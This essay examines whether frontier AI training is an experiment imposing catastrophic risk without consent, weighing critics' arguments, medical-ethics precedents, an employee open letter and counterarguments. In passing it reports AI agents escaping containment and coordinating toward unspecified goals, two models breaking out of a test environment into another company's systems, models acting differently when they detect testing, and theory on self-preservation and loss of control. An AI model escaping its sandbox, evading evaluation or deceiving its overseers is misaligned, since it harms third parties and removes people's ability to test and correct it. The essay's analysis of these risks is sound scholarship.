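# Frontier AI Training as an Experiment Without Consent, and the Precedents for Reviewing First-of-Kind Experiments

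## The charge and the background it needs

Critics accuse the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) of experimenting on everyone without asking. António Guterres, Secretary-General of the United Nations, made a version of this charge to the world's governments on 6 July 2026, when he opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. He said that an experiment is under way on whole societies "without a plan and without consent", and that most nations have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

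Four months later Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, used a similar image. "We are all guinea pigs in an enormous experiment," he told an audience at the Technical University of Berlin on 6 November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*, and he said a dozen people were running it. (Radar Digital also publishes in Portuguese and Spanish, so the quotation may be a translation.) Bengio is the most cited living scientist, and he is called one of the three "godfathers" of AI because he helped develop the deep neural networks behind today's systems, as CBS News noted in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He complained in Berlin that makers of aircraft, buildings and medicines have to satisfy independent evaluators that their products are safe, while AI companies do much of the evaluation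 of their own systems.

### Two claims in one charge

Guterres and Bengio both say "experiment", but they are worried about different things.

Guterres was talking about AI that people already use. His examples were elections, jobs and, above all, children, whose schooling, friendships and private questions AI reached before anyone had asked how it would affect them. The claim is that companies are changing society without its permission. This kind of harm builds up over time, and some of it is visible while it happens, so governments can still step in. Guterres proposed one such intervention, child-specific safety testing with independent oversight for any system a child can access.

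Bengio shares that worry and has a larger one. He told AFP in September 2026 that humanity is "losing control" of AI and needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). On this view, building ever more capable AI exposes everyone to a chance of catastrophe, and people who have never used a chatbot are as exposed as anyone else. The worst case is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects, after which no government could step in.

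The claim about catastrophe is the main subject here. "The charge" means the claim that frontier AI training is an experiment that imposes risk on everyone without their consent.

This worry is no longer fringe. In June 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Johnson's UN News report on the Geneva meeting, *From AI to 'killer robots'*. Bengio co-chairs the panel, so its warning is not wholly independent of his. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in its October 2026 share prospectus that sufficiently advanced systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks, and that its own safeguards might not prevent them all, Radar Digital reported. Few other industries have to list human extinction as a risk. But the admission should not be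 given too much weight, because companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the admission includes no estimate of how likely the danger is.

### How a developer makes and uses a frontier model

A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable existing models, and a frontier training run is meant to produce one. Training has several stages, and much of the argument over the charge depends on which of them is dangerous.

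The longest stage is usually *pretraining*. The developer starts with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) arranged so that text goes in and a prediction comes out. At first the numbers are random and the predictions are worthless. A training program feeds the network passages of text, and at each point the network gives a probability to every word that might come next. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. The score for one word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct word. Developers watch the average score fall as the program repeats this step over trillions of words, which takes thousands of chips weeks or months. The network learns rules of grammar, facts of chemistry and programming techniques because they help with prediction, without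 anyone writing them in.

The resulting model is good at continuing text but rather poor at being useful. In *further training*, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, rewards it for answers that human raters or other models prefer, and sets it large numbers of problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. This makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. Developers also train models this way to work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by running programs, searching the web or operating other software. The model is therefore already taking actions during training, usually inside a sealed-off computing environment.

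*Testing* covers what the model can do and what it tends to do. Staff and sometimes outside evaluators check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users or works around restrictions. Several developers have published a frontier safety framework, a set of rules specifying which safeguards a model needs if it has certain dangerous capabilities.

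The next stage is *internal use*, the developer's own use of a model before, or without, releasing it to the public. Employees have the model write software, run experiments and help build its successor. *Release*, if it happens, is the last stage. The developer may offer the model through a website or a paid API, which it can later shut off, or it may publish the model's parameters, which it cannot withdraw afterward.

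Real projects don't follow this sequence strictly, since developers test half-trained versions, start internal use while tests are still running, and go on training after release. But the rough order matters to the charge. A check just before release would be enough if the danger lay only in release, but it comes too late if a model can do serious harm while its makers are using or testing it, or if someone can steal it. In that case, the time to ask whether the project is safe is before the training run starts. The incidents of 2026 have made the dangers of the earlier stages harder to dismiss. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped their containment and coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified".

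### Why nobody can read off a model's abilities in advance

An engineer can calculate what load a bridge will carry before construction begins, but a developer has no comparable way to predict a model's skills before a frontier training run. The developer writes the learning procedure, and the procedure produces the parameters. Inspecting those hundreds of billions of parameters reveals only fragments of what the model will be able to do.

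By training a series of small models first, developers can forecast a large model's average prediction score fairly well, but they can't infer from that score which skills the model will have. Consider a ten-step programming job in which any error makes the whole job fail, and assume that errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 11% of such jobs (0.8 to the tenth power). At 95% per step it completes about 60%, and at 99% about 90%. Someone who looks only at finished jobs would see models go from nearly useless to dependable within a generation or two, even though progress on each step was gradual. A forecaster who had measured the individual steps could have predicted this, so some of the surprise is due to poor measurement. But the forecaster would have had to know which steps to measure, and for a skill that no model yet has, that is often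 guesswork.

Anthropic's Mythos is a recent example of a model whose danger the developer had to judge after creating it. According to a profile of Bengio by the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous to release publicly because of its ability to hack into software infrastructure. Bengio says in the profile that the national security agencies of several countries are "really concerned". Anthropic may well have expected its next model to be better at hacking, but that is different from knowing how much better it would be. By the time the company could act on what Mythos could do, the model already existed, and Anthropic could only decide whether to release it.

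Testing a finished model reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. Testers find only the abilities they look for, and a model can often do more once someone gives it better tools, better instructions or more time. A newer problem is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. This makes testing before release harder, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and to which 100 experts contributed. Bengio discussed the report in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In his view, deception, cheating and awareness of being tested had gone over the past year from theoretical concerns to concerns supported by some evidence. In September 2026, nine researchers in Germany and elsewhere gave their views on whether frontier development should slow down. According to the summary of their answers in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung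 nötig?* ("Is slower AI research necessary?"; Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026), they favour regulation and evaluation, and regard the risks as real but hard to measure.

"Unknown capability" can still be an overstatement, because the broad kinds of danger are familiar. As Bengio wrote in his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), researchers predicted most of today's harms years or even decades ago. But a developer cannot say before a training run how far each danger will have advanced in the new model. Knowing that would probably be more useful in deciding whether to start the run than knowing the kinds of danger.

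### Experiment, risk and consent

An *experiment* here means something people do deliberately without knowing how it will turn out, at least partly to find out. Frontier training fits this definition reasonably well, although a company would add that it is also making a product, and the companies' defenders dispute the label.

The image of the guinea pig fits Guterres's schoolchildren, whose lives a new product alters directly, but it is slightly misleading for the claim about catastrophe. A guinea pig is the subject of an experiment, whereas most people in that claim are more like the neighbours of a laboratory. Nobody is studying them, but an explosion would reach them. The distinction matters in practice because the rules of medical research cover people enrolled in a trial in great detail and bystanders in far less.

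Even if no harm occurs, the neighbours have been subjected to *risk imposition*, which means that somebody has exposed them to a chance of harm. A driver who races through a village and hits no one has still put the people on the pavement at risk. Whether they have a complaint depends on how large the risk was, what the trip was for, and whether they had agreed to it. So the charge can hold without a disaster, but only if the chance of one is large enough to matter. People disagree enormously about how large that chance is.

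*Informed consent* is agreement by a person who understands the risk and is free to refuse. A patient, for example, can read about a drug's side effects and decline to join the trial. Frontier training makes both conditions hard to meet. No one can properly explain the risk because no one can measure it, and people can't refuse it because the experiment exposes everyone on Earth. Whether a collective procedure, such as a vote, could replace billions of individual decisions is a separate and difficult question.

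A *first-of-kind experiment* creates conditions its makers have never observed, so no record of earlier trials shows it to be safe. The first nuclear explosion was such an experiment, while the thousandth flight of an airliner is not. Frontier training runs fall between the two. Each new model resembles the one before it, which most likely did no great harm, but the run is meant to produce a model that can do things its predecessor could not. Critics and defenders disagree about how much reassurance the earlier models provide.

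### Three precedents

People have sometimes carried out a *pre-experiment review* of a first-of-kind experiment, assessing possible harm to outsiders before the experiment starts. The cases below are useful because each has a published record and a known outcome, though none closely matches AI.

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. Before the first test in July 1945, its physicists calculated whether the bomb's heat could set off a nuclear reaction in the air and burn up the whole atmosphere. Their work can serve as an example of a review done in secret, during a war, by the people who wanted to run the experiment.

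Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, physicists published assessments of whether its particle collisions could create something that would destroy the Earth. The review was public and the physicists had to answer outside critics, so the case can show what public argument adds. It can also show how far evidence from nature can make up for the lack of earlier trials.

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program onto the early internet. It spread much faster than he had intended and disrupted thousands of computers. Of the three experiments, this is the only one that nobody had reviewed, and the only one in which the feared kind of harm, or anything like it, reached outsiders. It shows how one person's test can escape their control even if they mean no harm.

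## The case that frontier training is an experiment on people who never agreed to it

Critics rarely set out the charge step by step. Most of them put it in a sentence or an image and leave the reader to supply the reasoning. In what is probably its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers start a frontier training run to produce a model whose abilities nobody can specify beforehand.
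2. Such a model could cause an existential catastrophe, and nobody has shown that the chance of this is negligible.
3. The catastrophe would reach everyone, including people who had no part in the project and stood to gain nothing from it.
4. It is wrong to expose people to a chance of death that nobody has shown to be negligible, unless they have agreed to it or a body with legitimate authority has approved it on their behalf.
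5. The people at risk have not agreed, and no such body has approved the runs.

Therefore the companies wrong everyone else each time they start a frontier training run, whether or not any harm follows.

The argument depends most on premise 2, which concerns the size of the risk. Somebody who lights a gas stove in a block of flats also exposes the neighbours to a chance of death without asking them, and nobody minds, because everyone knows the chance is tiny. The critic claims only that nobody has shown the chance of catastrophe from frontier training to be negligible. This is much easier to support than a specific figure such as 10%, which no one could prove because no one can measure the chance. But it puts the burden of proof on the developer, and a defender of frontier training can fairly ask why the developer should bear it.

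### The taxi driver who asks first

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine riding in a taxi with two close family members. A drawbridge ahead has begun to rise, and the driver asks whether to jump it. A successful jump would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, thinks Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had even more reason for restraint when deciding whether to release GPT-5 in August 2025.

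Häggström sees three differences between the taxi driver and Altman, and thinks they all count against Altman. The passenger knows the odds of a fatal accident, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. The driver would be risking four lives rather than eight billion. Unlike Altman, the driver also asks for consent. The point about unknown odds is the weakest, because they might turn out to be far lower than 1%. Häggström accepts that a low enough risk would be acceptable, and he would not object to the manoeuvre if the chance of a fatal accident were 10⁻³⁰.

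The small benefit in the story, five minutes saved, also matters. If the passenger were bleeding badly and the hospital were across the canal, many people would tell the driver to jump. Häggström grants that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but he says the possible loss exceeds the one in the story by an even larger factor. Defenders of AI development dispute that comparison. But even the bleeding passenger would want to be asked, so the case for asking doesn't depend on the benefits being trivial.

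Häggström supports premise 2 in three steps. First, a machine could far exceed humans in the abilities needed to take over the world, because evolution probably hasn't produced the highest possible intelligence and thinking does not seem to require a biological brain. Second, developers could build such a machine fairly soon. Third, unless they make sure its goals match human values, it may develop other goals and put them ahead of human welfare. In 2025, he considered the second step, about timing, the most debatable. For the third, he cites theoretical work on why almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, and experiments in which existing models misbehaved despite their developers' efforts.

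This is a reasonable argument that catastrophe is possible, but it doesn't establish a probability. Häggström judges current risk levels to be "well into the realm of double-digit percentages" without deriving the figure, and he says developers should have to demonstrate that the risk is small. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and no catastrophe followed. If each such release carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through ten would be only about 35%, so an uneventful record is some evidence against a risk that high. It is hardly any evidence against a 1% risk, since the chance of getting through ten releases would then be about 90%, and it is even weaker evidence about much more capable models.

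Most of Häggström's paper is about releasing a model, whereas the charge is about training one. He partly connects the two by arguing that a company testing a model before release has to let its testers use it, and that a model dangerously good at manipulating people could start with them.

### Can anyone consent to what nobody can predict?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that asking people wouldn't solve the problem. In the 2023 magazine article *Despite Doomsday Warnings*, he complained of companies "running an experiment on 8 billion people" without their consent. He was talking about chatbots, but his argument applies more strongly to superintelligent systems, which he fears most. People can't give informed consent to something they don't understand, and nobody can understand what building such a system would involve because nobody can predict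 what it would do. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yampolskiy concluded that such an experiment could never be ethical.

He explained the problem of prediction on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). Someone testing a program that books flights can list the likely mistakes, such as a departure date after the day the traveller needs to arrive, and check for each one. Nobody can write such a list for a system that does new physics, because the tester doesn't know what it will invent.

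But this argument about consent would also invalidate consent to the first human trial of a drug, in which volunteers agree to take a compound that no person has ever taken. They consent to the uncertainty itself, and their consent is valid because the danger is limited: the researchers have tested the drug on animals, the first doses are small, and the worst outcome affects a handful of volunteers. So people can consent to an experiment whose result nobody can predict, if someone can say how bad the result could get. Frontier training is hard to consent to more because it lacks any such limit than because it is unpredictable.

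People also don't need to foresee every step. A spectator can't predict the moves of a strong chess program but can predict that it will beat an amateur. Similarly, the public wouldn't need to know everything a superintelligent system was going to do if there were good reason to think the outcome would be tolerable. Yampolskiy thinks there can be no such reason, because he believes that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine. That comparison assumes what he needs to prove, because perpetual motion contradicts well-tested laws of physics and no comparably established law rules out controlling a more intelligent system. He has often put the chance of extinction above 99%, but he says the number expresses the impossibility of control and is not a measurement.

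If Yampolskiy is right, no amount of public consultation could make the experiment acceptable. He therefore wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, but would still allow narrow systems, such as a model that only predicts how proteins fold.

### The companies' own numbers

In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, accuses AI companies of tyranny because they are building what they themselves call an unprecedentedly powerful technology without the public's permission. Torres asks readers to imagine a fertiliser company in Toronto whose chief executive announces that its new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop it. Anthropic continues its work even though Dario Amodei, who runs the company, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe as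 high as 25%.

Critics can use this argument without estimating the risk themselves, because someone who puts the chance of disaster at 25% can't reasonably complain that the critics haven't proved the danger. Amodei's figure is a personal guess about AI as a whole, so it doesn't show that any particular training run is reckless, but it makes it awkward for his company to reject premise 2.

Torres is less convincing in arguing that, given the chance, people would probably vote to stop building more powerful AI. Torres cites a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Another survey, by the jobs site Glassdoor, found that the share of US employees with a favourable view of AI had fallen from 81% in 2019 to 43%. These surveys show that the companies can't assume the public is on their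 side, but plenty of people worry about cars and social media without wanting to abolish them.

Altman apparently once saw the problem. Torres recalls that in 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. Altman said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never created the board. Torres calls the promise a lie, but an outsider could not easily tell whether Altman lied or OpenAI abandoned a real plan.

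### Technology as a social experiment

Scholars of engineering ethics have described technology as an experiment on society for more than forty years. In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger argued that every engineering project is an experiment on a social scale, because engineers begin with incomplete knowledge, can't be certain of the outcome, and learn from how the finished product performs. The people a project affects are therefore its human subjects, and engineers owe them something like informed consent. Where no one can identify those people individually, Martin and Schinzinger thought a group representing people with similar interests and exposure could consent for them, provided the relevant information had circulated widely.

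In *Society as a Laboratory* (1994), the German sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer argued that some scientific research can't be confined to the laboratory. Laboratory tests can't fully show how a nuclear reactor will behave over decades of operation, or how a genetically modified organism will spread in the wild. Researchers find out by building the reactor or releasing the organism, which exposes the public to risks that used to stay with the researchers. Similarly, AI developers can measure many of a model's skills in-house, but they can't determine how it will behave in all the situations it will encounter outside.

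Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, then asked when such experiments are acceptable. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) argues that regulators usually try to judge a technology by forecasting its social effects, but nobody can foresee the most important effects of a revolutionary technology. He proposes treating its introduction as a social experiment and judging how well the people in charge conduct it.

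*The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a paper on biofuels, points out that the term "experiment" implies an explicit aim of learning and the possibility of stopping, so on this view the word is not an accusation. One could even complain that frontier training is too little like an experiment, because competition pushes companies on to the next model before they have learned much from the last.

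Some philosophers doubt that "experiment" is the right term. According to *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to a collection of papers on experiments and new technologies, Peter Kroes argues that the idea of control loses its standard meaning once an experiment involves a whole society. Viola Schiaffonati responds to a similar difficulty by distinguishing control through anticipation from control through monitoring and correcting a technology already in use. For most technologies, the second kind makes up for a good deal of poor forecasting, but it would not help after an existential catastrophe. Protection against that has to come from anticipation, which AI developers are bad at.

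### Van de Poel's conditions, applied to a training run

Van de Poel derives his conditions from four principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy, and be just. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, a paper that applies his framework to AI at work, lists responsibility as a fifth principle that he added. He wrote the conditions for technologies entering society, so they apply to a training run only to the extent that the run, or the model it produces, can affect people outside the company.

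The largest group of conditions concerns harm. The first is that experimenters should have *no other reasonable way* to learn what they want to know. Frontier developers mostly meet it, because studying small models shows only part of what a large one will be able to do. Yampolskiy would object that nobody needs the knowledge, since narrow systems could provide most of the benefits.

Experimenters should also *monitor* the experiment and *contain* its risks. Developers try to do both, but in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta…*. After that incident, it's hard to say that developers meet either condition.

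Experimenters should be both able and willing to *stop*. A company can end a training run within minutes, but it has strong reasons not to while its rivals keep going. Developers have a mixed record on *gradual scaling*. Each model resembles the one before, but they often start the next run while they are still discovering what the last model can do. Experimenters should also *avoid lock-in*, meaning commitments that make a technology hard to abandon. A single run creates little lock-in, though the money a company borrows to pay for it may create a lot. Finally, the experiment should not undermine society's *resilience*, its capacity to recover from a shock. Any serious chance of existential catastrophe violates this condition, because society could not recover from one.

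The condition that people can reasonably expect *social benefits* is the easiest to meet. Häggström himself describes GPT-5 as a highly useful product for many millions of customers.

Van de Poel also wants a *clear division of responsibilities* for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment. Frontier safety frameworks partly provide this inside each company. It is much less clear who outside the companies would be responsible for halting a run that looked dangerous.

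Frontier training does worst on autonomy. The people affected should be *informed*, but companies usually say little about a model until it is nearly ready for release. A *democratically legitimate body* should approve the experiment, but a company's management usually does. The people affected should have *influence* over how the experiment proceeds, but outsiders have almost none beyond lobbying and protest. They should also be able to *withdraw*, but deleting a chatbot app does not protect them from a catastrophe.

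The first condition on justice is that *vulnerable people* should get extra protection or extra benefit, and nothing in a training run provides either. The second is that *hazards and benefits* should be fairly distributed. In the worst case the hazard is equal, because the developers would die with everyone else, but the profits go mainly to the companies and their investors. The third is that experimenters should be able to *reverse the harm or compensate for it*. Neither would be possible after human extinction.

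A training run therefore clearly meets the conditions on benefits and partly meets several of those on harm, but it fails on autonomy and repair. Medical ethicists weigh the underlying principles against one another, so failing on one does not automatically rule out an experiment, and a very large benefit might make up for weak consent. The failure on repair is harder to offset because van de Poel's approach depends on people learning from their mistakes.

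### The comparison with medical research

The rules of medical research grew out of scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners. The Belmont Report of 1979 followed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for four decades to watch the disease progress. Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance at Tilburg University, thinks AI needs a similar response. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Taylor writes that social media and generative AI involve constant experiments on people, with no institution to prevent harm.

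Taylor's examples include biometric and payment systems that organisations tested in refugee camps, and African mobile phone companies that offered their customers to firms as test subjects for new financial technology. She argues that the software industry has made this normal by releasing products in "continual beta" and watching what users do. Medical ethics assumes a bounded experiment with a visible group of subjects. Taylor wants regulators to widen the definition of an experiment, because an experiment on a whole society is often invisible to the people in it.

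All of this concerns AI that people already use, so it supports the complaint about social change more directly than the charge about catastrophe. But the medical codes also bear on catastrophe. The Nuremberg Code makes voluntary consent essential, and its fifth article forbids any experiment where there is prior reason to believe that death or disabling injury will occur, "except, perhaps", where the experimenting physicians also serve as subjects. AI developers come close to that exception, because they would share everyone else's fate in a catastrophe. But a doctor who joins an experiment on volunteers shares a risk that the volunteers have accepted, while the public never agreed to the risks of frontier training.

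Under the Belmont Report, as summarised by Beskow (2015), consent must be voluntary, and researchers must ensure that participants understand what they are agreeing to. This duty to ensure understanding grows with the seriousness of the risk. US regulations add that researchers should get consent before the research begins, give people time to consider, and minimise coercion, according to UC Santa Cruz's guidance for its researchers, *Informed Consent*. Taken at face value, these standards would require the fullest explanation for frontier training, because its possible harm is the greatest.

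Medicine often falls short of its own standard for informed consent. Studies show that participants in medical research have "highly variable and frequently poor understanding" of the main facts, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services. Critics of AI companies should be careful not to hold them to an ideal that hospitals rarely reach. But a hospital that explains a trial badly has still tried to inform the patient, and the patient can still leave the trial.

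### The objection from the law, and the Facebook study

The rules on human-subjects research don't cover training a model, for at least three reasons. First, the main US regulation, known as the Common Rule, applies to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund, and frontier companies train their models mostly with private money. (Separate rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them.) Second, the regulation defines a human subject as, roughly, a living person about whom the researcher obtains information, either by interacting with them or by using identifiable private data. Somebody who would die in an AI catastrophe is not a subject in this sense. The contractors who rate a model's answers come closer, but the developer is studying the model rather than the contractors. Third, under the rule, review boards should disregard the possible long-range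 effects of applying the knowledge that a study produces.

The critics reply that this shows a gap in the rules. Legislators wrote them in response to particular abuses, none of which involved training a neural network. Whether the law covers a practice doesn't settle whether it is right. The Tuskegee study went on for decades before the United States had rules that would have prevented it.

A Facebook experiment makes it possible to test this reply. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users, showing some fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words. It then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014. People who saw less positive material wrote slightly less positively themselves, a difference of about one word in a thousand.

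Facebook had not asked the users whether they would take part. Kramer and his co-authors wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its review board did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment on its own and Hancock had seen only the results. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern. It acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but said that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

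The reply about a gap is persuasive here. Facebook deliberately altered what identifiable people saw, recorded how they reacted, and published the findings as science. If a university had done the same with a federal grant, an independent review board would have had to consider it. The board might well have approved it, even without individual consent, because the risk was so small. It's hard to see why the source of the money should decide whether a study gets reviewed, and Maryland, for one, applies the federal standards to research on people there regardless of who funds it.

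The Facebook case helps Taylor more than it helps people who make the charge about catastrophe. A chatbot company that tries two versions of a product on its users is doing much what Facebook did. A frontier training run has no comparable subjects, so it would fall outside the Common Rule even if a legislature extended the rule to every private company in the country. The people at risk are bystanders, and societies usually protect bystanders without asking each of them for consent. When someone plans a chemical plant, for example, a public authority examines the plant and decides whether the owner may build it. The legal gap is real, but a licensing authority would fill it better than consent forms would.

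### Stopping until the public agrees, or proceeding under review

People who make the charge want different things, and premise 4 allows for both. Some want companies to *stop until the public agrees*. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Torres wants the companies to shut down any research that would make AI more capable. Häggström would also tell the companies to stop. He argues that they need *collective consent*, meaning authorisation through a procedure, such as a vote, that binds people who disagree. He does not ask for each person's agreement, since that would give everyone a veto. Instead, he wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

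Others would let companies *proceed only under public review*, with an authority that answers to the public and can examine a training run before it begins and refuse permission. The public wouldn't have to approve of AI itself. This position follows naturally from Bengio's complaint that AI companies largely evaluate their own systems, while aircraft makers have to satisfy outsiders, and from Taylor's call for institutions that can scrutinise experiments.

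The 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked for a six-month halt, said that decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" (as reproduced by Longterm Wiki). It also said that developers should build powerful systems only once there was well-justified confidence that the risks would be manageable. Elected leaders could make the decisions and expert reviewers could establish the confidence, but these are different institutions.

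Stopping until the public agrees is the more demanding position, and it is hard to say what would end the stop. A referendum in one country would not establish consent in the others, and a majority might approve an extremely dangerous run. Public review is more familiar and could begin sooner, but reviewers would know as little as developers about what a model will be able to do. They might approve a run simply because nothing had gone wrong so far. Review answers the charge of experimenting without consent only if the authority is willing to refuse a run when the developer cannot justify it.

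### What the companies' employees wrote

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace the frontier deliberately. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reprinted the text with 1,224 signatures, and the number later rose to 1,376, according to Deseret News.

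The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. But by one count that Mowshowitz quotes, only about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

The employees asked for the means to slow down later. The Deseret News column describes their letter as if it asked for a slowdown now, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They did not mention consent, and their request is compatible with thinking that the current runs are perfectly acceptable. A group of state lawmakers went further in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that September. They urged the companies to coordinate the pace of development to avert a catastrophe,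 though this would still leave the decision with the companies.

The letter is valuable evidence for premise 2 because its signatories know the technology, mostly have a financial interest in its success, and still say that it could escape human control. The companies' support is weaker evidence, since a company risks very little by endorsing a request for somebody else to build something. But that doesn't explain why individual employees went well beyond the agreed text. *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), reproduces 70 comments that signatories left on the letter's website. Patryk Grzelak of Anthropic wrote, "Developing technology shouldn't require a leap of faith for our continued survival." Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, wrote that building systems smarter than humans when no one knows how to keep them under control is "objectively, an insane and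 suicidal thing to do".

Others were much calmer. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI in a few hands.

Outside the companies, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, thought the letter far too mild. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he objected to its opening statement that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed". Experts disagree, he wrote, over whether the chance that AI will destroy civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it immediately. His comparison assumes that both the optimists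 and the pessimists are worth listening to, but it holds even if the optimists are right, since no one would drive across a bridge with a 2% chance of collapsing.

Jason Wolfe of OpenAI came closest to making this charge. He strongly agreed with his company's stated view that the speed of AI progress should be decided democratically, not by each lab alone. He added that the public and policymakers can't make such decisions without the necessary information, and he called for more openness about frontier training and internal use. OpenAI and its competitors currently hold much of that information.

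## The case that the charge is mistaken or outweighed

People reject the charge for two reasons. Some deny premise 2 because they think the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is too speculative to give anyone grounds for complaint. Others accept that the danger is real, sometimes at levels that would horrify most people, but argue that going ahead is better than waiting.

A defender can't simply add these replies together, because the benefits that might outweigh a serious risk of extinction, such as an end to ageing, would require AI far more powerful than the sceptics expect anyone to build soon.

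### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument against premise 2 is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI is a tool, and that people can stay in control of it without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. By "normal" they don't mean trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

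The argument depends on the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. After a new method such as the language model is invented, companies have to build products with it, and customers have to adopt those products and reorganise their work around them. Each step takes time, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give institutions a chance to correct mistakes. They also think that a system has to perform well in minor tasks before anyone lets it make important decisions, and that a system prone to misreading its instructions would fail at those minor tasks. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

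*Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a follow-up essay from May 2026, compares two ways for governments to deal with dangerous capabilities. They can try to keep the capabilities out of people's hands, but rivals match frontier models within months, so the delay is short. The alternative is to invest in resilience. When worms spread across the early internet, people defended against them successfully with better software, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, and did not have to restrict access to computers.

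Narayanan and Kapoor call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. Public review of frontier training runs would act on anticipated harm, but a legislature could create it through normal procedures, and the burden would fall on the companies whose own experiment creates the risk. So it is less extraordinary by this standard than the restrictions Narayanan and Kapoor mostly have in mind, which punish toolmakers for what criminals might do. They would probably still worry that a licensing system would keep growing once it existed.

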